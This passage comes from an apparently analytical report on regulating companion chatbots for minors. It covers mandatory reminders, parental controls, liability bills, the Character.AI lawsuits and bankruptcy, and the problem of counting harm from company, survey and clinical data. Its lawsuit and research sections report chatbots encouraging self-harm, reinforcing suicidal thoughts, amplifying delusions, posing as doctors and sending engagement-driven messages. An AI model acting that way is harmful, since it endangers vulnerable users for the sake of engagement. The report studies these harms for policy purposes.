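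The trigger also works poorly for harms that develop slowly. A twelve-month study of users can measure hospital visits, but it cannot show whether someone who confided in a chatbot at 13 struggles to keep friends at 30. Bernstein cites research that followed socially isolated children for twenty years and found that they had a higher risk of heart disease. A regulator that waited for such results before acting could at best protect the next generation.

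If a harm takes twenty years to find, a company would need about as long to show that its chatbot doesn't cause it, and the chatbot would be obsolete long before then. A temporary restriction would in practice become permanent. The regulator could instead accept an earlier sign, such as whether users see their friends less after six months, but it would be guessing that this predicts the later harm.

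### Safeguards that nobody has tested

The demand for proof of safety is also awkward to apply to the safeguards themselves. Many chatbot laws require companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person. New York's earlier law on AI companions requires a reminder every three hours, according to WSHU (2025), and the new law leaves that requirement in force.

In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius criticise compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human. They argue that people who confide in a chatbot usually know this already and become attached to it anyway, so they learn little from a reminder. Reminders may also hurt the people they are meant to protect, because someone who feels that only the chatbot listens could feel more alone each time they see one.

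A defender of reminders could argue that some users, especially young children, may be confused about whether they are talking to an AI, and that companies should not profit from the confusion. That is a good argument for telling users at the start and answering honestly when they ask, but a weaker one for interrupting a distressed person every few hours. The evidence against reminders is also indirect, so lawmakers should not assume that reminders are harmful.

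The GUARD Act has moved closer to the critics' position. As introduced, it required every chatbot to tell users at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes that it was not human. The committee dropped the half-hourly disclosure but kept the one at the start, along with a requirement to tell users at regular intervals that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

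A company could test reminders fairly cheaply by sending them to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. That test would be illegal in New York, where everyone who uses an AI companion must get the reminders. Lawmakers could allow approved trials, or let the requirement expire unless someone shows that it helps.

New York's new limit on memory may be a bigger problem. A chatbot may not use personal information, including information about mental health, that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Hochul presented this as a protection for sensitive information, and it would also make it harder for a chatbot to build a false intimacy. But suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday evening asks how many painkillers are dangerous. A chatbot that could use Monday's message could recognise the danger and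 direct her to a crisis line, but the law, read literally, forbids it to use that message. The attorney general can make rules to carry out the law, and should at least try to make an exception for cases like hers.

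## The case for open access with targeted safeguards and legal liability

A ban on companion chatbots for minors excludes teenagers whom the chatbots would help as well as those they would harm. Some critics of bans therefore want governments to stop sorting users by age, but they disagree about the alternative. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, wants parents to decide what their children use and companies to guard against specific dangers. Several consumer and privacy groups want companies to be held liable when a chatbot injures someone. ITIF thinks a broad legal duty to prevent harm would itself cause harm.

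### Lessons from social media

ITIF set out its position in November 2025 in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* and expanded it in August 2026 in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. By then there were nearly 100 chatbot bills in the American states. ITIF argues that legislators are copying age checks and bans from social media laws, and that these measures cut children off from the benefits of chatbots without dealing with the risks. Children often get around bans. Adults have to prove their age too, which can mean giving up their anonymity, and some have no government ID. In ITIF's view, bans may also violate free-speech rights.

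ITIF accepts that recent suicides and violence "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", and it wants rules aimed at those dangers.

ITIF's evidence for the benefits is mostly about need. A companion is available at three in the morning, when friends and family may not be. Young people use companions to practise social skills, and some ask them about health or sexuality because they feel they can't ask anyone at home. ITIF cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that much of rural America is short of mental health professionals. These figures show that many teenagers want help, but not that chatbots give them good help. ITIF says the effects of companions are under-researched and asks Congress to fund studies, particularly of children.

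ITIF also rejects the comparison with cigarettes, because every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas one chatbot may be much safer than another. That is a good argument against banning all chatbots, but it supports a product-by-product trigger just as well. ITIF is less convincing on flattery. It cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer flattering models even when they give bad advice, and treats this as a reason not to restrict flattery. But if people like the chatbot that advises them badly, they are unlikely to protect themselves by switching to another.

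### The child flag

ITIF's main alternative to age checks is a "child flag". Congress would require makers of operating systems to include a setting that marks a device's user as a child. Parents could turn it on when setting up a phone, or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Parents would set the flag once per device, companies would not have to collect anyone's ID, and other adults would not have to do anything.

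Someone would still have to decide which content to restrict. ITIF raises this objection to age-check laws, asking whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as a "sexual conversation", but the flag it proposes has the same problem. The problem is worse for chatbots than for films. A censor can watch a film before release, but a chatbot writes each reply as it goes, so a conversation that begins with homework can turn to self-harm. The company would have to give flagged users a safer version throughout or shut them out completely, and shutting them out would amount to the ban ITIF opposes.

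The flag would work alongside other measures. Parents could limit a child's hours, filter content, and turn off flattery or daily login rewards. Companies would refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as California already requires of companion chatbots. ITIF also praises a Utah law under which a mental health chatbot must pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human therapist.

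### When the parent hears nothing

Parental controls do not protect children whose parents never turn them on, and those children may have the least support elsewhere. The controls can also fail when parents use them. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and linked each to a parent's account. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, covering eating disorders, drugs, suicide and self-harm. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents never received one, and none of the four parents was warned about eating disorders. The researchers judged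 49 of the 120 first answers harmful.

Four accounts are far too few to show how often alerts fail, and the questions were deliberately hard. OpenAI objected that the researchers' method is not applied consistently across AI products. A month earlier, testers at another organisation using a paid account did receive an alert about disordered eating. Still, a parent who receives no alert cannot tell whether the child is fine or the system missed something.

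Some teenagers have good reason to keep a conversation from their parents, so more alerts would not be a simple fix. ITIF criticises the CHATBOT Act on these grounds, warning that logs of their chats could endanger children whose parents do not have their interests at heart.

ITIF's best answer to absent parents is probably the crisis referral, which works whether or not a parent is paying attention. But Brinsa reports that some of the harmful answers in the October test included crisis resources, and a hotline number does little good next to advice on how to hurt yourself. ITIF could fairly add that bans also depend on parents, since children get around those too.

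### A duty owed to users

Supporters of liability do not want safety to depend on parents or on companies' promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that large AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents on how Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention", so unprompted messages like those in the invented rule do exist.

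The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results. If a child were still harmed, the family could sue, arguing that the company had not been careful enough.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill from January 2026, would make a company liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, "even if" the company had "exercised all reasonable care", a rule known as strict liability. The bill would class chatbots as products, like phone chargers and airbags, and it covers adults as well as children. It was drafted for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay.

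The bill would also bar companies from selling chat logs, training models on minors' messages or passing a chatbot off as a licensed professional. Users could sue for $5,000 for each privacy violation, or for their actual losses if those were higher. Companies would have to check their chatbots every month for risks to users, using measures set by a state's attorney general.

One clause is hard to reconcile with the aim of treating users alike. It would bar a company that knows or should know that a user is a child from processing the child's chats without a parent's consent, and legislators could set the age limit at 13 or 18. Because a chatbot has to process a message to answer it, a limit of 18 would mean that everyone under 18 needs a parent's permission to use any chatbot.

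### Putting a price on injury

Unlike a trigger, liability does not, at least in principle, require a regulator to count the people harmed or decide how much harm is too much. In the invented trial, the unprompted messages put an extra 200 people in hospital in a year. Suppose that the messages kept nobody out of hospital, and that each case costs the patient $50,000. If all 200 sued and won, the company would pay $10 million. It would drop the messages if they earned less than that, or rewrite them if a safer version cost less than the damages it avoided. The company's size would not matter either. A small rival with 20,000 users, which was a problem for both the trigger and proof of safety, would also have to pay for the injuries it caused.

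Many injured people never sue. If only one in ten did, the company would pay $1 million and might well keep a feature that earned it $5 million.

It would also be hard to identify the 200 people who were hospitalized because of the messages. Hospitals treated 1,000 people who got them, and 800 would have been there anyway. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, but the chance for a typical patient in this group is only one in five, so every claim based on statistics alone would fail. A transcript may be stronger evidence, because it can show that a chatbot urged a particular boy to hurt himself on the night he did.

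The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), has a broader objection to strict liability. He thinks courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of an AI system, so strict liability could discourage systems that do much more good than harm. The people a chatbot has helped do not appear in court. If a companion chatbot kept 300 people out of hospital and put 200 in, a harm study would show a net benefit, but the company would owe damages to all 200. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a carmaker must pay when an airbag fails, even though airbags save many lives. That reply is strongest when the company could have fixed the fault without losing the benefit.

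A duty of care is gentler because a careful company owes nothing, but courts have to decide what counts as careful. ITIF calls such duties vague and expects them to produce expensive, frivolous lawsuits. It also expects companies to protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a partial answer in published safety tests, which would give courts something concrete to judge. Under the EPIC bill, courts would not have to judge whether a company was careful, but the bill does not define "injury", so they would have to decide whether emotional dependence counts.

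### The lawsuits so far

Megan Garcia, the mother who testified to the Senate, sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that a chatbot reinforced her son's suicidal thoughts. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases. The families also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal. According to Fortune (2026), the families argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google.

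Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. The court dismissed Garcia's case that October. No jury decided whether a chatbot had caused any of the injuries. The companies did not disclose the terms, so other chatbot companies cannot see what an injury cost, which weakens the argument about prices.

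State governments have also sued. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and Pennsylvania alleges that the chatbots posed as doctors.

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and more suits that November alleged that ChatGPT had manipulated users and worsened their delusions. Fortune reported that cases against OpenAI were ongoing in January 2026. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips likens one of the allegations to Kentucky's claim that Character.AI subjected children to an "uncontrolled experiment".

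The lawsuits may have changed Character.AI's behaviour. The company began directing users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Egypt Independent presents these changes as following the lawsuits, whereas ITIF describes the block on minors as a response to a new Californian law. Both probably contributed. The block came about a year after Garcia sued, which is roughly how long the hypothetical harm study would take. It also applied to all minors, including any the chatbots had helped. Fear of liability can therefore lead a company to impose the kind of ban that ITIF wants legislators to avoid.

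### A defendant that runs out of money

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer could then run the app without taking on the existing lawsuits, and people with claims against the old company would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

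Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. WIRED reported that Disney had asked Character.AI to go bankrupt so that it could avoid the lawsuits (Park, 2026, *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*). The court notice lists an agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. The date shows that Disney was involved by then, but not whose idea the bankruptcy was.

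Character.AI offered its app, models and users' chat histories for sale separately. The opening bid of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named the investment firm Octave Advisors. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of chats without further consent from users.

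Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. They asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale, and cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models.

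Character.AI valued Smirks and Pangs' winning bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats will move so that users can keep their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. That addresses part of the states' objection, but, as Jones points out, deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

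The two winning bids total about $52 million, and some of that is not cash. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). People with injury claims may therefore receive only part of what they are owed. Someone whose injury is discovered in ten years may have no company left to sue.

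The EPIC bill would help a little. It covers anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot, so an injured user might be able to sue a richer partner, as the families did with Google. It would also forbid the sale of chat logs, and seems to make no exception for a buyer who takes over the whole app. At $5,000 for each of 21 million accounts, damages could reach $105 billion, which a bankrupt company could not pay, so an order stopping the sale would help users more.

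Americans for Responsible Innovation treats lawsuits as a backstop and wants companies to test their chatbots before release. Requiring tests is the better reply to the complaint that courts act only after someone has been hurt. It also makes the proposal similar to Bernstein's, except that companies would not need a regulator's approval before selling their chatbots.

Lawmakers could also require chatbot companies to carry liability insurance, so that injured users could be compensated even if the company went bankrupt. Insurers would charge more for dangerous chatbots, which would give companies a reason to make them safer. But to set premiums, insurers would need to estimate how many users each chatbot is likely to injure, and liability was supposed to make counting injuries unnecessary.

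## Whether harm to AI users can be counted

A regulator applying a trigger would need to know how many users a chatbot harms, and so would an insurer setting premiums for the chatbot company. SEBI could use brokers' records to work out how many traders were harmed. Companies, pollsters, doctors and journalists have produced figures about chatbot users, but most of these figures don't measure harm.

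### One unit, one ledger and a natural zero

Trading losses are all measured in money, so SEBI could add one person's losses to another's. The brokers' ledgers recorded every trade and the product each customer had traded. SEBI also did not need an expert to confirm that anyone who finished the year below zero had lost money.

Dependence on a chatbot has no clear unit of measurement. Hours of use are a poor measure, because a student who revises with ChatGPT for three hours may be less dependent on it than someone who spends twenty minutes asking it whether to leave a marriage. Dependence also has no natural zero, since most people rely a little on whatever they use every day. Delusions are hard to count too, because no sharp line separates them from ordinary odd beliefs, and a psychiatrist has to decide which is which.

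Self-harm is closer to a trading loss because an injury either happened or it didn't. But people often hide it, and a hospital that treats it has little reason to ask which apps the patient uses. Usually nobody has both the company's record of the conversations and the hospital's record of the injury.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. SEBI counted the money people lost, a figure that was close to the harm and already recorded. It did not measure how many traders fell into debt or became depressed, which would have needed much the same research as a study of chatbots. Hospital treatment for self-harm is probably the nearest equivalent for an AI regulator.

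### What a company can see

The best-known company figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress and estimated how common they were:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
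| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so the user shares can't be added together to get 0.37%. In the suicide row, OpenAI counted users only for explicit signs but counted messages for both explicit and implicit ones. The estimates miss anyone who is in distress but doesn't type it, and they don't cover what happened to people after they closed the app.

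OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT responded in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65%. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous one. A regulator may find these figures more useful than the first set, because a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes in a way it isn't for its users' moods.

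Even so, the test results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, less often than two accountants would usually agree on whether a trader had lost money.

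A year later, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that this was their average use, and that under 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. A few teenagers can use ChatGPT very heavily even when the average is low. If ten million teenagers used it, 2% would be 200,000 people, and the report's figures do not distinguish teenagers who were revising for an exam from those who could not stop.

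OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). OpenAI took this as a sign that its measures work. But some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect requires a comparison with similar teenagers who didn't see one.

### From a weekly share to a number of people

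When OpenAI published its 2025 estimates, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the two and got 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million expressing suicidal intent. The arithmetic for the second figure is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

This figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT each week, so many users would have been suicidal whether or not it existed. Some of them may have felt worse after talking to it, and others better. The figure also leaves out people who were harmed by a conversation but never mentioned suicide.

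Adding up the weeks doesn't give an annual total either. Fifty-two weeks at 1.2 million make 62.4 million "user-weeks", which count someone who is suicidal all year 52 times. The same weekly share could mean 1.2 million people a year, if the same people showed signs every week, or 15.6 million, if each person showed them in four weeks of the year.

Incidence is the rate of new cases, so OpenAI would have to follow accounts over time and record when each one first showed signs of illness. That would still overstate the number of new cases, since some people would have been ill before they opened an account.

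### How the detector changes the figure

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it faces a trade-off between missing real cases and flagging people who are fine. When a condition is very rare, even a small rate of false alarms among healthy users can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's million weekly users are suicidal, a true rate of 0.10%. A company could choose any of these three invented detectors:

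| Detector | Real cases it flags | Other users it flags | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 100 | 0.07% |
| Middling | 800 | 700 | 0.15% |
| Loose | 950 | 2,000 | about 0.30% |

The reported share more than quadruples across the rows, although the users are the same. A regulator with a trigger at 0.10% would act on the second and third figures but not on the first, so a company that measures its own harm has a reason to prefer the strict detector.

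The regulator can correct for this if it knows how often the detector is wrong. If *f* is the share of users flagged, *r* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *b* the share of other users it flags by mistake, then

true rate = (*f* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

For the middling detector, *f* is 0.15%, *r* is 80% and *b* is about 0.07%, which gives the true rate of 0.10%. But the estimate depends heavily on *b*. If the regulator believed *b* was 0.10%, it would estimate the true rate at only 0.06%. To measure *b* precisely enough to distinguish 0.07% from 0.10%, clinicians would have to review a very large random sample of conversations that contain no sign of distress, and agree about them.

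OpenAI warns that it will keep changing its methods and that future figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Improving a detector makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable unless someone runs the old and new versions on the same conversations. A regulator could require this test whenever a company changes its method.

Tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents show how much a detector can miss. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the system sent two alerts across 450 prompts.

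OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence to alert a parent than to count a user in its estimates of distress, so the tests do not show how many people those estimates missed. But a regulator that counted alerts would badly undercount teenagers in danger.

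### What people report about themselves

A survey can reach users of every chatbot, and it does not depend on a company's detector. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 81% of children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those who used chatbots, 35% did so every day, according to bdnews24 (2026).

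Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 53% of the children who used chatbots told Ofcom they did so for homework or other schoolwork, and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The second group is about 7% of all children online. As the article points out, Ofcom measured what children said they did, not whether it harmed them. A child may enjoy a fictional conversation without being attached to the chatbot, or rely on it for advice without describing that as company.

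Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary widely with the wording of the question. A survey for the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people about emotional support, companionship and social interaction together, and a third had used AI for at least one of them, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. In Ofcom's survey of adults, only 8% reported using chatbots for mental health, according to bdnews24. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a RAND finding that up to 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. These surveys also cover different age groups and countries, so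 the differences between their results are not evidence of a trend.

A survey could ask about harm directly, but it would need a much larger sample than Ofcom's, which included about 1,600 children who used chatbots. If one user in a thousand had come to serious harm, a sample of that size would have a one-in-five chance of including none of them. A survey would also miss children who had died and probably those in hospital.

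### What doctors write down

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They checked more than ten million clinical notes for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost. Neuroscience News reports that chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of the patients.

That is 0.07% of the patients, which happens to match OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted signs of illness among everyone who used ChatGPT in a week. The Danish team studied people in psychiatric care, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, and counted cases in which a clinician had noted a link with chatbot use. The team believes that the real number of affected patients is much higher, which is likely, because a keyword search can't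 find chatbot use that clinicians never asked about.

Searches like this also produce false alarms. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose notes mentioned AI between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent ill effect, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. A regulator that relied on the keywords alone would have counted more than two and a half times as many cases as the raters did.

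Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode. In 18 of the 28, the raters thought the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem. Incidence measures new cases, so a regulator would have to decide whether making an illness worse counts as a new case of harm.

*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their patients' mostly negative experiences with chatbots. One Vanderbilt psychologist had seen delusions escalate in seven patients in a year. Some of the seven may be among the 28 in the hospital's records, so adding the two counts could count some people twice.

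Some cases never appear in a clinician's notes. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A search of her medical records would have found nothing to connect her death with ChatGPT.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether particular patterns of conversation come before a crisis. But the study starts with people who are already ill, so it cannot show how common such crises are among users in general. Measuring how common they are would require following a random sample of users through hospital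 records, and that depends on whether regulators can get company data.

### Asking a question that has an answer

News-based databases mostly hold cases dramatic enough for the news to report. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations and near misses as well as injuries, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it encourages submissions with a leaderboard. Its total can therefore rise just because volunteers submit more reports.

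Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to get more out of such sources by fixing the question before they count anything. Their question has four parts, which they filled in as follows for chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between American users and conversational AI systems.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
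- **Risk event:** the system encourages these or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year.

Mengesha and colleagues measure how often chatbots answer suicidal users badly. This rate has a definite denominator, unlike the question of whether chatbots are making people hurt themselves. Every conversation with a suicidal user goes into the denominator, and a bad answer counts as harm even if the user ignores it and is fine. The study therefore counts dangerous responses rather than injured people, but at least this is clear to everyone.

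The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching reports for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The cases of harm described in those reports rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two reports, one about OpenAI's own statement on suicidal users and the other about an assessment of chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. In a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

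The press record for 2025 contains either a handful of cases or a hundred thousand, depending on how one treats a couple of articles. It also has no denominator for calculating a rate, and nobody knows what fraction of cases reporters hear about. That fraction probably changed when families began to sue, since a lawsuit gives journalists a document to report on. Mengesha and colleagues therefore use the databases only as a minimum for the true number.

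For an actual estimate they turned to OpenAI's figures. They applied the weekly 0.15% to the American users of all the main chatbots, whose number they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. They then estimated how often the chatbots responded badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
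| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The total number of bad responses rose, but the rate per conversation fell. The framework calls this trend "mitigating", and would call it "escalating" if the rate had risen too. Using rough assumed uncertainties, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 58.6% chance that "mitigating" is the right label and a 9.8% chance that "escalating" is. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

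The direction is plausible, but the totals are doubtful. The 0.15% figure dates from October 2025 and describes one company's users, but the estimate applies it to other companies' chatbots and to the period since January 2024. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's results on challenging conversations, which OpenAI warns do not represent ordinary traffic, so the real number of bad responses may be far below 4 million.

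Mengesha and colleagues reply that errors which stay the same from year to year cancel out in a trend. That is fair, but a trigger usually depends on a level. A regulator that restricted chatbots for mishandling more than 10% of such conversations would act on the estimate of 33% even if the true share were 3%. The researchers themselves say that their categories do not measure the absolute scale of a harm, and that measuring harms as private as this one requires surveys and company data.

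### Whether to count benefits

SEBI subtracted each trader's gains from the same trader's losses, which was easy because both were in rupees. A chatbot's benefits and harms are often measured in different units. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That figure measures use rather than benefit, just as Ofcom's 9% measures company rather than dependence. Even if every one of those teenagers learned something, better marks and hospital admissions have no common unit in which to subtract one from the other.

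A regulator should certainly count benefits measured in the same unit as the harm, as the invented trial of unprompted messages did with hospital treatment. Mengesha and colleagues likewise say that a full analysis must subtract any harm the AI prevents.

A net figure can still hide harm to one group. If a feature keeps 200 lonely adults out of hospital and puts 200 teenagers in, the net harm is zero, but a regulator could switch the feature off for teenagers and leave it on for adults. It would know to do this only if it published separate figures for each age group.

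Other benefits should be weighed after the harm has been counted, when deciding what to do about it, and only the benefits that a restriction would remove are relevant. For example, help with homework is a good reason not to ban ChatGPT for teenagers. It doesn't justify letting ChatGPT send them unprompted messages at midnight, because a restriction could stop those messages without removing the help.

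### What each side would accept as a count

Supporters of a trigger need the most rigorous count. They have to define the harm in advance, include users who were not harmed, detect harm the same way throughout, and estimate how much harm would have occurred without the product. None of the existing figures meets all four conditions. A count of hospital treatment for self-harm could, if someone linked hospital records to AI companies' records.

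Bernstein wants companies to prove that their chatbots are safe, so imposing a restriction would take much less evidence. Lawsuits, clinical reports and failed tests would be enough. Common Sense Media, for example, relied on its tests of more than 4,000 prompts when it called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. A company that wanted its product back on the market would then have to produce the more demanding count of harm. OpenAI's current figures would presumably not satisfy Bernstein, because they measure how often users are in distress and do not establish that ChatGPT is safe for them.

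ITIF accepts that individual deaths justify targeted rules, such as a requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. It would probably want benefits counted too before anyone restricted access, but its complaint that AI companions are under-researched applies to the benefits as much as to the harms. Someone could sue a chatbot company without a count, because the case needs evidence about only one person.

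Dependence on a chatbot is the hardest case for a trigger. Supporters of a trigger could leave dependence to other rules, or they could count what the chatbot does instead of what the user feels. A company could use its logs to count how often its chatbot pleads with people who are trying to leave, and a regulator could check that count with test accounts.

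## Whether regulators can obtain the data

SEBI can count trading losses because the firms that hold the records need its permission to do business. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), SEBI's latest loss study, combined records from fifteen brokers, two stock exchanges, the clearing houses that settle trades and the depositories that hold people's shares. The brokers' records covered 7.9 million of the 8.8 million individuals who traded equity derivatives in the 2026 financial year.

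SEBI joined these records using each investor's Permanent Account Number, a tax identifier. It could therefore recognise a customer with accounts at three brokers as one person, and compare that person's trading losses with the shares they owned. Brokers also attach a code to every order, and one digit of the code shows whether an algorithm placed it.

The records had gaps. SEBI, for example, knew the declared income of only 55% of the traders in its sample. But an AI regulator starts with much less data. Chatbot companies don't usually need a licence, they have no general duty to send anyone records regularly, and no shared ID number links a person's records at OpenAI, Character.AI and a hospital.

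American and European authorities can demand some of the data. Most of their powers over chatbots are new, and nobody has yet used them to publish a rate of harm.

### What the FTC asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the broadest request so far in September 2025. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they measure and limit the harm their companion chatbots do to children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). The FTC used its Section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

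The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer 23 numbered requests. Several of the answers would help a study of user harm. Companies had to state how many people in each age group used their chatbots each month, and how many minutes the median user and the heaviest 5% of users spent on them. They had to break down complaints by topic and age group, and to list every chatbot reply that they had "associated with a Negative Impact", with its date, the user's age group and what the company did about it.

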